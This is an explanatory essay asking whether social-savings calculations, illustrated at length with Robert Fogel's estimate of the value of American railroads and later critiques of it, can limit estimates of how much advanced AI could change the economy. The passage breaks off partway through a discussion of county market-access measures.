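# Can social-savings estimates limit how much advanced AI could change the economy?

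## The question and the measures it depends on

Social saving measures a technology's value to an economy as the extra cost of doing exactly the same things without it, usually expressed as a share of national income. The American economic historian Robert Fogel made the measure famous in the 1960s, when he put the social saving of American railroads at under 5% of national product, a small figure for something many people had thought indispensable. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has a similar reputation, and the question is whether such a calculation can limit how much advanced AI could change the economy. A related argument is that AI may take decades to raise productivity, as steam, electricity and computers did.

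Published estimates of how much AI could change the economy "span orders of magnitude", according to Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, forecasts that AI will add no more than 0.66% to productivity in total over ten years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate a growth model under two sets of assumptions, and under the more dramatic set income becomes infinite around 2060.

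This gap comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from differences in what the estimates measure. Acemoglu estimates how much AI would add to productivity within a decade, while Jones and Tonetti trace the path of income over half a century.

### What counts as transformative

Several definitions of "transformative AI" concern what machines can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term only for AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) mean AI that makes capital (machines, buildings, software) a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. Neither definition includes a growth rate, and machines could meet the first in a laboratory years before firms installed enough of them for the effect to show in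 the national accounts.

Other definitions of transformative AI set a threshold for growth in productivity or output. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* requires total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined, to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. Korinek, Jones and colleagues assume that TFP would grow by 1% a year without AI, which puts the threshold at roughly 3 to 5% a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports a much higher threshold from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker, who uses the term for AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30% a year.

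An economist could therefore rule out Cotra's kind of transformation without ruling out the other, which has a lower threshold. The lower threshold is harder to rule out and is the fairer test of the claim that AI cannot be transformative. Transformative therefore means TFP growth of at least 3 to 5% a year, sustained for years.

In the looser of its two senses, "explosive growth" means growth at about ten times the usual rate. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, sets it at 30% a year for the world economy, against about 3% since 1900. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also requires world output to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count.

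In the stricter sense, the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy that grows at a steady 30% a year becomes very large but stays finite. If instead each doubling of income takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes 35 years, then all the doublings together take 35 + 17.5 + 8.75 + … = 70 years, and income is infinite in year 70.

A model that predicts an infinite value in year 70 can be useful even to readers who don't believe that prediction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the infinite value as a sign that the equations hold only over a limited range, and that something outside them must take over before that date. A model without a finite limit is therefore an argument that growth could accelerate for a while, but the equations do not determine how long.

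### One-time gains and faster growth

A level effect raises output once, while a growth effect raises the rate at which output grows. American income per person is a natural baseline because it has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The table compares three one-time gains with three lasting changes in the growth rate. It assumes that the one-time gains arrive in full today and that growth then continues at 2%.

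| Change | Years until income doubles | Income after 35 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None: 2% a year | 35 | 2.0 |
| One-time gain of 5% | 33 | 2.1 |
| One-time gain of 20% | 26 | 2.4 |
| One-time gain of 100% | 0 | 4.0 |
| Lasting rise to 3% a year | 23 | 2.8 |
| Lasting rise to 10% a year | 7.3 | 28 |
| Lasting rise to 30% a year | 2.6 | about 9,700 |

A one-time gain of 20% would be huge, and would bring the doubling of income forward by nine years. After that, the economy would stay 20% richer than it would have been without the gain.

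A rise in growth from 2% to 3% is worth less at first than the one-time gains. It takes five years to match the 5% gain, almost 19 years to match the 20% gain and 71 years to match the 100% gain. Over ten years, the horizon Acemoglu uses, a modest growth effect can easily be smaller than a one-time gain. Over a century, the rise to 3% is worth more than any of the one-time gains in the table.

Real gains build up gradually, which makes a one-time gain hard to tell from a lasting rise in growth. If the 20% gain arrives evenly over ten years, growth is almost 3.9% a year for the decade, then returns to 2%. After five years, an observer with only the growth figures could not tell whether the faster rate would last.

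The same arithmetic applies to smaller changes. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% leaves output per head 7% higher after a decade. If growth then returns to 1.5%, the gain stays at 7%, a level effect that took ten years to build up. Research can work in the same way. In the model of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run level of the stock of ideas but does not change its long-run growth rate.

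### An island with a translation program

An invented example shows how the basic measures are related. The people of an island earn $1 million a year and spend $40,000 of it on translation, buying 1,000 pages at $40 each. Then a translation program cuts the price to $10 a page, and the islanders buy 3,000 pages. The island has the same workers and machines as before, and all other prices are unchanged.

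To value the program, an economist has to specify the **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened without it. The most important part of the counterfactual is the **next-best alternative**, the method people would have used instead. If the alternative is a human translator at $40 a page, the program saves $30 a page. If a mainland agency would by now have offered the work at $25, the program saves only $15. Nobody can observe an agency that never opened, so choosing the alternative always involves some judgment.

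The social saving is the extra cost of having a human translator produce this year's 3,000 pages. At an extra $30 a page, that is $90,000, or 9% of the island's income. This overstates the benefit because the islanders bought only 1,000 pages when the price was $40 a page, so the other 2,000 must be worth less than $40 each to them.

**Consumer surplus**, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, allows for this. If demand rises evenly as the price falls, buyers gain $30 on each of the original 1,000 pages and an average of $15 on each of the 2,000 new ones. The total is $60,000, or 6% of income. Counting only the original 1,000 pages would give $30,000, or 3%.

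The gaps between these figures depend on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. If the islanders would buy exactly 1,000 pages at any price, all three methods would give $30,000.

Gross domestic product, or **GDP**, is the market value of everything the island produces in a year. Spending on translation has fallen from $40,000 to $30,000, but the islanders spend the other $10,000 on something else, so GDP in plain dollars is still $1 million. Statisticians have to correct for prices to see the change. If they record the whole fall in price from $40 to $10, real GDP is about 6% higher by the kind of index that American statisticians use. The inputs have not changed, so **TFP** is also up by about 6%.

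GDP and consumer surplus happen to agree on the island, but they can differ. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize work by Coyle and Poquiz on how GDP misses free digital goods and quality improvements in personalized services. Such gains can be large for consumers without showing up in GDP.

GDP can also grow more than TFP, so a ceiling on TFP is not automatically a ceiling on GDP. If the islanders invest some of their gain in new machines, GDP rises further and TFP does not. This is how Acemoglu can estimate a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% but a GDP gain of 1% or 1.5%, the figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports. Trammell and Korinek show that in the extreme case where machines substitute perfectly for workers, output can keep growing through the accumulation of machines alone, even if technology does not improve.

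The share of the island's GDP spent on translation, its **cost share**, has dropped from 4% to 3%. Multiplying the old share by the price cut (4% × 75%) gives a saving of 3% of GDP, the same as counting only the original pages. Economists use this shortcut, or similar ones, to forecast AI's effect from the tasks it makes cheaper.

The share fell because the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how easily one task or input can replace another, is below one. Translated pages got much cheaper, but they can't replace food or housing, so the islanders spend most of their income as they did before. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below one in their model. Every task is then essential, and even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. If the elasticity were above one, an item that got cheaper would take a growing share of spending, and growth in its output alone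 could eventually sustain growth in the whole economy.

Much of the dispute about AI depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Trammell and Korinek put it at no more than one today, and their definition of transformative AI amounts to a claim that AI would raise it.

### What a bound can limit

A bound on AI's economic effect could apply to the size of a gain, its timing or the long-run growth rate. An argument for a bound on one of these does not establish a bound on the others, although people often write as if it did.

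The island's $90,000 is an upper limit on what one program is worth in one year, in the uses the islanders found for it. The calculation is the same whether those uses took six months or thirty years to develop, and a better program next year would need a new calculation.

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) is about timing. Moll and Imas are responding to AI insiders who have forecast growth of 10 to 15%, 30% or even 100% a year. They call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They expect the explosion in capabilities to continue, and they decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100. Their position is therefore compatible with AI eventually multiplying income many times over.

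The best-known evidence on the growth rate is that American growth has stayed steady at about 2% a year. In a passage that Conversable Economist (2026) quotes, Jones observes that apparently none of electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics or the computer changed this long-run rate. The obvious inference is that AI will not change it either.

But each of those inventions may have been a level effect, and growth of 2% a year may be what a steady supply of level effects adds up to. The growth rate would then depend on how often inventions arrive as well as how big they are. If AI sped up their arrival to two a year, each worth 5%, growth would be just over 10% a year, even though no single technology was worth more than 5%. This is the main reason to be wary of drawing conclusions about long-run growth from a figure like Fogel's, even if the figure is sound.

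A number is an upper bound if all the simplifications behind it push it up, and a lower bound if they all push it down. If some push it up and others push it down, it is an estimate, even if its inputs were chosen cautiously.

On the island, 9% is an upper bound on what translation buyers gain, because it values 2,000 pages at more than they are worth to anyone. The 3% is a lower bound, because it leaves those pages out. The 6% is an estimate based on a guess about how demand responds to price. The 9% is an upper bound only if the benefits stay within the translation market. If translated manuals helped the island's boatbuilders design a better hull, the $90,000 would not include the hull's value, and the true gain could be more than $90,000.

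Published work on AI contains numbers of each type, and the wording does not always show which is which. Korinek, Jones and colleagues call their figures for AI's effect on innovation "likely a lower bound" because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. This omission supports the label because it is a reason to think the figures are too low, and "likely" is appropriate given the remaining uncertainty.

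Acemoglu's result, which he words as a ceiling ("no more than"), holds as long as AI works through cost savings on individual tasks. It also depends on how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares it with a forecast by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put different inputs into the same formula. Jones and Tonetti give the two results as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year for Acemoglu and 0.7 for Aghion and Bunel. Since the formula can produce both results, it gives estimates, and treating one as a limit would require an argument that the inputs cannot go higher.

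## How Fogel put an upper limit on the value of railroads

Around 1960, most historians thought the American economy could not have grown as it did without railroads. Christopher Savage, in a history of transport, wrote that farming, industry and the settlement of the West would hardly have been possible without them. W. W. Rostow, an economist who argued that countries "take off" into sustained growth, wrote that railroads had done more than any other single thing to start take-offs. His list of countries where railroads had been decisive began with the United States.

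Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, laid out the evidence for this view before arguing against it. Chicago overtook St. Louis as the trading center of the West because it had better rail connections. Boats carried six times as much freight as railroads in the early 1850s, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. Between 1841 and 1850, railroad mileage grew by 160%, lumber production by 150%, and pig iron production by 100%.

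Fogel accepted all of this, but he pointed out that it shows only that railroads and the economy grew together. Even the fact that railroads took traffic from boats is weak evidence of a large economic effect, because a small price advantage can be enough to win a whole market. Fogel imagined a Chicago wheat shipper who makes nine cents on each bushel. If a railroad can deliver the bushel for two cents less than a boat, the shipper's profit rises by 22%, so he has a very strong reason to switch. Yet two cents a bushel on all the wheat in long-distance trade came to only $3.3 million a year, when national output was about $12 billion. The railroad could have taken all of this traffic from the boats and added less than 0.03% to national output.

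Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013) applies the same reasoning to video recorders. VHS drove out Betamax in the 1980s. An economist can learn something from that about the difference between the two formats, but not about how much home video was worth.

Stanley Lebergott took the argument to its extreme, reasoning that if boats and trains both survived in open competition, neither can have been cheaper, so the railroad's social saving must be zero. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) points out that this would follow only if boats and trains were perfect substitutes, and they were not.

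### The formula

Wide use, then, is not a measure of value. An economist also needs to know how much the new method lowers costs, and the formula for social saving combines the two:

Social saving = (old unit cost − new unit cost) × quantity carried after the innovation

For the island's translation program, this is ($40 − $10) × 3,000 pages, or $90,000.

Fogel compared the actual cost of moving goods in 1890 with what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places that year by water and wagon. The term "old" cost is a little misleading here, because it refers to a cost in 1890, not in the years before railroads. Fogel used prices in place of costs, as most economic historians do, because records of costs are rare. This is safe only where competition keeps prices close to costs.

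Fogel calculated the saving only for 1890, but he had a reason to think his result also applied to the previous half-century. Railroads were more efficient in 1890 than they had ever been, and long-distance trade in farm products had grown about as fast as national income. So if the saving was a small share of income in 1890, it had been a small share in earlier years too. The argument doesn't extend to later years, so it puts no limit on what railroads were worth in 1910.

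### Long-distance trade in farm products

By 1890 the Midwest grew 71% of the country's grain, while the states from New England to Pennsylvania grew only about a third of the wheat they ate. Fogel began with the trade that filled this gap, which he called interregional trade. It ran from a few Midwestern collecting cities, such as Chicago and St. Louis, to about ninety cities in the East and South. He counted four products (wheat, corn, beef and pork) and estimated their total at 15.7 million tons.

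If wagons had been the only alternative to railroads, the saving would have been enormous. Wagon transport cost about 25 cents per ton-mile (one ton carried one mile), and rail cost less than one cent. Moving 12.7 million tons of grain 900 miles at an extra 25 cents per ton-mile comes to almost $2.9 billion. Fogel added livestock and the cost of roads and reached about $4 billion. That was more than a third of gross national product (GNP), the output of a country's residents, and 43% more than all the income that originated in agriculture. Nobody would have paid that much, so the trade would have stopped.

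But goods could also have gone by water. Every one of the Midwestern collecting cities stood on a navigable waterway, as did 39 of the 43 most important destinations, although seven of those 39 were on waterways that had fallen out of use because of the railroads. The rail rate on wheat from Chicago to New York was about half a cent per ton-mile, nearly four times the water rate. Water routes were much longer, at 1,574 miles on average against 926 by rail, but on published rates alone it would still have been cheaper to send everything by water. Fogel then added the costs that the water rates left out.

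| Extra cost of shipping by water in 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Larger stocks, to allow for slow boats and frozen waterways | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Canals and river works that taxpayers had financed | 18 |
| **Social saving** | **70** |

Slow boats and winter ice had been the decisive arguments against water transport, but nobody had estimated their cost. Fogel did so by calculating what merchants would have spent on holding extra stock. If boats took a month longer than trains and ice closed the waterways for five months, the eastern cities could have stored an extra half-year's supply. That stock would have been worth about $297 million. Tying up that much money at 6% interest would have cost $18 million a year, and storage another $30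 million.

The total of $70 million is 0.6% of GNP, the figure Fogel gave in his book *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). In 1962 he had called it "about 1 per cent". A social saving can never be larger than the full cost of the alternative. Boats and a few wagons could have carried the same goods for about $158 million, so even if the railroads had carried them for free, the saving would have been only 1.3% of GNP.

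Fogel planned to find the cheapest routes with linear programming, a mathematical method for choosing the best plan under constraints. The economic historian Davis wrote in a review essay on the 1964 book that Fogel never solved the problem and used the routes he assumed the solution would have contained. Fogel deliberately made several of his other choices to make the railroad look more valuable. For example, he assumed that farming would not move closer to the eastern cities, although some of it surely would have without railroads.

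### From the farm to the collecting city

Grain also had to get from the farm to Chicago, a trade Fogel called intraregional. The railroad was worth more here because many farms were far from water and would have needed wagons without it. According to Leunig, replacing wagons produced 85% of the total saving in the version of the estimate that Fogel called alpha.

The assumption that every shipment would have gone ahead makes the estimated saving too high on these routes. If a hypothetical farm's crop sells for $500 and costs $50 to send by rail or $900 by wagon, the formula records a saving of $850. But without a railroad the farmer would stop growing the crop, and the loss would be at most $450.

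Fogel therefore made two estimates. **Alpha** assumes that every shipment still takes place and counts the cost of moving it by water and wagon, as the formula requires. **Beta** assumes that the remote farms close and counts the lost value of their land. Fogel calculated alpha from a sample of counties in the North Atlantic states, which he admitted might not represent the whole country. For beta he could use nationwide land values, and he found that three-quarters of the loss would have fallen on Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas.

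Without railroads, Americans would probably also have dug more canals. Fogel checked routes and gradients on detailed maps and concluded that 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, would have been worth building. He also assumed that more roads would have been improved. Davis reports the results as shares of GNP.

| Saving on trade within regions, 1890 | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs only | 2.5% | 1.8% |
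| With indirect costs | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| With indirect costs, new canals and better roads | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The canals and roads matter more than the choice between alpha and beta. They cut the alpha estimate by more than half, so that estimate depends heavily on canals that were never built. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), Fogel found that if the canals had cost twice as much to build as he estimated, the saving on all farm products would have risen only from 1.8% to 1.9% of GNP. Paul David, one of his critics, calculated that the canals would have returned more than 50% a year to society on the money invested. If that is right, somebody would plausibly have built them.

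### The total, and why the figures differ

Adding the 0.6% for long-distance trade to the 1.2% for trade within regions gives 1.8% of GNP, or $214 million, for farm products. Fogel then extended his results to all other freight, "rather crudely" in Leunig's judgment, and concluded that the total, excluding passengers, was at most 4.7% of GNP.

Some sources instead give Fogel's result as 2.7%. This is the long-distance 0.6% plus the beta estimate of 2.1%, so it covers only farm products and assumes no new canals or better roads. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, quote about 1% "if adaptations were permitted", which is close to the lowest beta estimate. None of these numbers is wrong, but only the 4.7% covers all freight.

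According to Davis, the book's main conclusion is that without railroads, Americans would have reached the income per person of January 1, 1890 by March 31 of that year. In his 1962 article, Fogel had equated three months of growth with a saving of 1% of national income, but that saving covered only long-distance farm trade. By the same conversion, a saving of 4.7% equals a delay of about fourteen months, which is still short for the loss of something many historians had thought indispensable.

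Peter McClelland identified two errors that could make Fogel's figure too low to be an upper limit. If railroads charged more than their costs, the true saving in resources was larger than the saving in price. Canals might also have become congested and more expensive if they had carried the railroads' traffic. Fogel tested both kinds of error in 1979. Allowing for railroad rates above cost raised the saving on farm products from 1.78% to 1.93% of GNP. Including the cost of parallel canals along 5,000 miles of rivers, in case the rivers were too shallow, added only a tenth of a percentage point. These checks concern the cost of transport. The figure omits effects elsewhere in the economy, such as the larger factories that cheap freight made possible.

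The historical data leave more room for disagreement than these checks suggest. Albert Fishlow, who studied American railroads at about the same time and with the same method, put the 1890 saving at roughly twice Fogel's figure, a difference of about $600 million. Leunig attributes such differences mainly to how researchers treat the data, especially how they estimate the cost of the alternative transport, which nobody can observe directly. So 4.7% is an upper limit given Fogel's view of what boats and wagons would have cost. Leunig considers Fishlow's figure of about 10% equally legitimate.

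### Railroads in other countries

Leunig's survey collects estimates for many countries and restates them all on Fogel's assumption that the amount of traffic does not depend on the price.

| Country and year | Social saving of railroads, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Britain, 1865 (freight) | 4.1 |
| United States, 1890 (Fogel, freight) | 4.7 |
| United States, 1890 (Fishlow) | about 10 |
| Spain, 1878 | 7.5 |
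| Spain, 1912 | 11 |
| Mexico, 1910, and Brazil, 1913 | about 20 to 40 |
| Russia, 1907 | 4.6 |
| Colombia, 1924 | 4.8 |
| China, 1933 | 0.5 |

The figures for Mexico and Brazil are probably high because those countries had few canals, so their railroads replaced mules and wagons. Fogel's calculation supports this. With wagons as the only alternative, his American figure exceeds 30%, in the same range as the Latin American ones. Fishlow found the same pattern within the United States. The trunk lines, the country's busiest routes, accounted for only 8% of the total saving because most of them ran where good canals already existed, while the most valuable lines were those that replaced bad roads.

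Russia, Colombia and China do not fit this explanation as well. Leunig suggests that they may have had too few railroads, better rivers, flatter land or less internal trade, but we cannot tell which from the totals alone. The estimates are also hard to compare because different people made them for different years, using different assumptions. Even a single author can be unsure. William Summerhill, for example, published two estimates for Brazil, one half the size of the other.

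Spain is one of the few countries with good estimates of the social saving for two dates. The saving rose by almost half in the 34 years after 1878, as the railroads carried more of the country's traffic. The 1878 estimate was therefore not a limit on what railroads could do for Spain.

### Why the formula overstates the gain

Boyd and Walton (1971), in *The social savings from nineteenth-century rail passenger services*, objected to the quantity in Fogel's formula. By using the traffic of 1890, Fogel had in effect assumed that the price elasticity of demand was zero. Leunig gives plaster casts as an example of a good for which this is about right, since the price of plaster does not affect how many bones people break. Demand for passenger travel does depend on price, because many people who took the train would never have paid for a stagecoach.

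The size of the error depends on how far the price fell and how strongly demand responded. Set the new price at 1 and call the old price *r*, so that *r* = 2 means the price has halved. Suppose demand has a constant elasticity *e*, a negative number, so that people buy a quantity *P*^*e* at price *P*, which is 1 at the new price.

The social saving is the price difference times this quantity, or *r* − 1. The gain in consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve between the two prices. That means adding up the quantity *P*^*e* over every price from 1 to *r*, which gives

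(*r*^(*e*+1) − 1) / (*e* + 1)

Dividing the second result by the first gives the share of the social saving that buyers really gain:

consumer surplus / social saving = (*r*^(*e*+1) − 1) / ((*e* + 1)(*r* − 1))

At an elasticity of −1, this expression becomes zero divided by zero. But the area under the curve is then the natural logarithm of *r*, so the ratio is ln *r* / (*r* − 1). If the price halves, the ratio is 0.693 / 1, or 69%. If the price falls to a tenth, the ratio is 2.303 / 9, or 26%. The table gives the ratio for other cases.

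| Old price as a multiple of the new | Elasticity 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 69% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 67% | 46% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 48% | 26% | 10% |

So the formula works well only for small improvements. Passenger travel in England and Wales in 1865 is an extreme case of a large one. James Foreman-Peck estimated that stagecoaches would have cost at least eight times as much as trains and that the elasticity of demand was −1.3. With those numbers, the social saving is 4.5 times the consumer surplus. With his alternative assumptions of a twelvefold price difference and an elasticity of −1.5, it is 7.7 times the consumer surplus.

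Fogel's figure for wagons shrinks even more. Wagons cost at least 25 times as much as trains, and at an elasticity of −1 the gain to users would be about 13% of the social saving. A saving of a third of GNP would then become a gain of 4 to 5% of GNP. This is only a rough indication, because nobody knows whether demand would have kept the same elasticity over such a wide range of prices, but it suggests that much of the wagon figure comes from shipments that would never have taken place without railroads.

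Boyd and Walton argued that an elasticity of about −1 fitted the evidence on rail passengers, and using it cut their estimate of the saving by 45%. In 1979 Fogel agreed with them and wrote that it was time to "move from guesses about the relevant elasticities to estimation of them". He calculated that an elasticity of −1 would reduce his own estimate of the saving on farm products by 28%, from about 1.8% to 1.3% of GNP, and Fishlow's estimate for freight by 48%.

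The reductions differ because the price gaps differ. By the formula above, a 28% reduction means that transport would have cost a little under twice as much without railroads, and a 48% reduction means that it would have cost more than three times as much. There is therefore no standard percentage to subtract from a social saving to get the gain for users.

Later studies of Europe found large corrections too. In *Time is money* (2006), Leunig estimated the social saving of passenger trains in England and Wales at 14% of national income in 1912, and the consumer surplus at 6%. Most of the social saving came from time saved. For German railroads in 1895, Myszczyszyn estimated social savings at 2.8% or 5.0% of GDP, depending on the version of the formula. With an elasticity of −1.38, these estimates fell to 1.3% and 2.2%.

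The overstatement did not weaken Fogel's original argument. He wanted to show that railroads were not indispensable, and an estimate that is small despite being too high is good evidence for that. Steckel and White note that the historians of Mexico and Brazil wanted a realistic estimate instead, so they used elasticities to lower their figures. This made sense because a large figure that is overstated is weak evidence of a large gain. For example, if transport without railroads would have cost four times as much and the elasticity was −1, a social saving of 40% of national income would mean a gain to users of about 18%.

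## What the railroad estimate left out

Fogel assumed that traffic would not shrink without railroads, which raises his 4.7% estimate. But the estimate is an upper bound only if his other simplifications do not lower it by more, and nearly all of them concern what happens outside the freight market.

Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, sets out the theory behind the bound. Metzer argued, and Jara-Diaz showed mathematically, that the benefits to transport users equal the benefits to the whole economy if every other industry is competitive and has constant returns to scale (doubling the inputs doubles the output). Four more conditions concern transport itself and what came after it.

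| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Carriers charge what an extra ton costs them | The saving in price differs from the saving in resources |
| Boats and wagons could carry the railroads' freight at 1890 unit costs | Doing without railroads costs more than the formula assumes |
| Firms that ship goods sell them at cost | Extra sales bring a gain outside transport |
| Those firms have constant returns to scale | Larger output makes their goods cheaper |
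| Railroads provide the same service as boats and wagons | The value of new services is missing |
| Railroads have no effect on later invention | Some of the gains in later years are missing |

### Prices and crowded canals

The social-savings formula uses prices, but a country gains only when costs fall. If a railroad lowers its rates without lowering its costs, its customers gain what its owners lose. In *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, McClelland (1968) argued that this problem was so serious that Fogel's and Fishlow's figures "bear no direct relationship to what they claim to measure".

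In McClelland's example, a canal charges 20 cents to carry a ton of wheat one mile, although the extra ton-mile costs it only 5 cents. The other 15 cents goes toward upkeep and profit. If a railroad takes the traffic at 12 cents, shippers save 8 cents, but the country saves resources only if the railroad's extra cost is below 5 cents, so the formula gives too high a figure. If the railroad has the larger margin, the formula gives too low a figure, which would not be an upper bound.

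American railroads as a whole were not very profitable. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) put the railroads' return on capital at 3.5% in 1890, and Crafts cites about 5% for British railways. Low profits don't prove that rates were close to the cost of carrying an extra ton, because railroads could charge well above that cost and still earn little after paying for their track.

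McClelland also worried about crowding on the canals, because water traffic might have grown as much as sixfold without railroads. Merchants had already complained of crowding on the Erie Canal during the Civil War, when nearly all the locks on its western section were single. But Leunig points out that more traffic could have justified larger canals and vessels, which would have lowered the cost of shipping. In 1979 Fogel checked his estimate by allowing for high railroad rates and for extra canals, and it barely changed. Both conditions probably failed in places, but neither failure seems large enough to overturn his result.

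### Competition and scale in other industries

David (1969), in *Transport innovation and economic growth*, raised a more ambitious objection. If a factory's costs per unit fall as it grows, cheaper transport also makes its goods cheaper to produce, because the factory can reach more customers and expand. David suggested that such gains could be ten times the social saving. Ten times Fogel's 4.7% would be nearly half of GNP.

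Leunig accepts the principle but notes that David neither named any industries with falling costs nor estimated the effect in them. He suggests the mail-order company Sears as an example. Its 1897 catalog ran to 786 pages and offered perhaps 40,000 products. Selling on that scale depended on sending huge numbers of parcels quickly and reliably, which canals could not have done. But the social saving already includes some gains from larger markets. Metzer showed that the benefit of bringing more land into cultivation is one of them, so adding it separately would count it twice.

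The evidence on factories does not favor David. According to Hornbeck and Rotemberg, most economic historians think manufacturing had roughly constant returns to scale in this period. They also found that when a county gained better access to markets, it got more factories but not noticeably larger ones. Their data don't cover large retailers like Sears, so David could still be right about those.

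Firms can also become more productive by locating near each other and sharing workers, suppliers and ideas. Economists call this **agglomeration**. Cheap transport encourages it because a firm can then serve distant customers from one city. Crafts cites simulations by Venables and Gasiorek in which effects of this kind make the total benefit up to 50% larger than the benefit to transport users. Crafts and Mulatu later found only a small effect for Britain in 1911. The effect was small because good canals already existed, which is also why Fogel's figure was low.

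The correction for market power is easier to derive. Suppose transport costs fall by *t* per unit and a firm passes the whole saving on to its customers. On its existing sales of *Q* units, they gain *tQ*. If the price is *p* and the elasticity of demand, ignoring the minus sign, is *η*, the firm sells *ηQt*/*p* more units. Each of them brings in a margin *m* above what it costs to make and deliver, an extra gain of *mηQt*/*p*. Dividing by *tQ* gives the correction:

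total benefit / transport benefit = 1 + *η*(*m*/*p*)

With an elasticity of 0.5 and a margin of 20% of the price, the total benefit is 10% larger than the transport benefit. Crafts reports a figure of about 10% for the British economy in the late 1990s. He thinks the correction probably does not matter for goods such as grain and coal, which made up much of the railroads' freight.

None of these corrections weakens Fogel's bound much. They apply to the gain to transport users, which is smaller than the social saving when demand responds to price. If the 28% reduction Fogel calculated for farm products held for all freight, his 4.7% would fall to 3.4%. Adding 50% for agglomeration would then raise it to 5.1%.

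### Fast travel as a new good

Crafts notes that train fares were often higher than fares on older kinds of transport, and that passengers paid them because trains were faster. A formula based on fares alone leaves out the time these passengers saved, so it gives a negative social saving for them, as if the railroad had made them poorer.

The usual remedy is to add the value of the time saved, which depends on what passengers earn. Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán (2023), in *The Growth Contribution of Colonial Indian Railways in Comparative Perspective*, estimate that railways had raised Indian GDP per head by almost 14% by 1912. Time savings contributed little in India because wages were low, but contributed considerably in Argentina, where wages were higher. The 14% is not directly comparable with Fogel's figure because it includes the contribution of investment in railways. A social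 saving leaves that out because the same money could have earned a normal return elsewhere.

Counting hours still treats a fast journey as a slow one with time left over. It cannot value a day trip to a city 100 miles away, which no stagecoach passenger could make at any price. To value something new, an economist has to estimate how much people would have paid for it before they went without. Crafts gives an approximation from the economist Jerry Hausman:

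gain to buyers ≈ revenue / (2 × elasticity of demand)

If the elasticity of demand is 2, a 1% price increase reduces sales by 2%, so along a straight demand curve a 50% increase would eliminate all sales. Some buyers would have paid almost 50% more and others hardly any more, so buyers gain about 25% of the price on average. If the elasticity is only 0.5, because there are few good substitutes, their total gain equals the seller's revenue. Hausman valued voice messaging in the United States at $1.27 billion a year.

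Fogel's 4.7% estimate leaves out passenger travel, so it doesn't limit how large the railroads' total effect could have been. For freight, he accounted for speed by adding the cost of the larger stocks that eastern cities would have needed with slower transport. This works for wheat, which stores well, but not for fresh meat shipped in refrigerated railcars.

Later inventions are even harder to include. A social saving takes one year's technology as given, so it cannot show whether railroads helped to create the technology of later years. Hornbeck and Rotemberg cite Perlman's finding that railroads were associated with more patents, although part of the increase was in low-quality ones. This hints at an effect but does not give its size.

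### Estimating the loss from land values

A social saving is also of little use for studying structural change, such as the move from farms to factories, because the calculation assumes that people go on doing what they did before. In 1974 Jeffrey Williamson tried to estimate the value of better transport with a general equilibrium model, in which prices, wages and output in all markets adjust together. Kahn later criticized the model, and Leunig wrote in 2010 that no other economic historian had estimated a social saving this way.

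Donaldson and Hornbeck took up the problem in 2016 with new maps of the transport network. They could not simply compare counties with and without railroads. Railroads ran almost everywhere by 1890, companies may have built them where they expected growth, and a new line in Ohio could change trade in Iowa. So they calculated each county's **market access**, which adds up the population of all other counties and gives less weight to those that are expensive to reach:

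market access of county *o* = sum over all other counties *d* of (*τ*^−*θ* × population of *d*)

Here *τ* is the cost of a good delivered from *o* to *d*, as a multiple of its price at *o*. *θ* measures how quickly trade falls as *τ* rises.

Shipping goods by wagon to a market of 10,000 people 100 miles away costs 23.1 cents per ton-mile, or $23.10 per ton. Shipping them by rail costs 0.63 cents per ton-mile plus 50 cents each for loading and unloading, or $1.63 per ton. Hornbeck and Rotemberg, who use the same method, estimate an average price of $38.70 per ton of goods and a *θ* of 3.05. With those values, *τ* is 1.60 by wagon, and the market counts as about 2,400 people. By rail, *τ* is 1.04, and the market counts as about 8,800.

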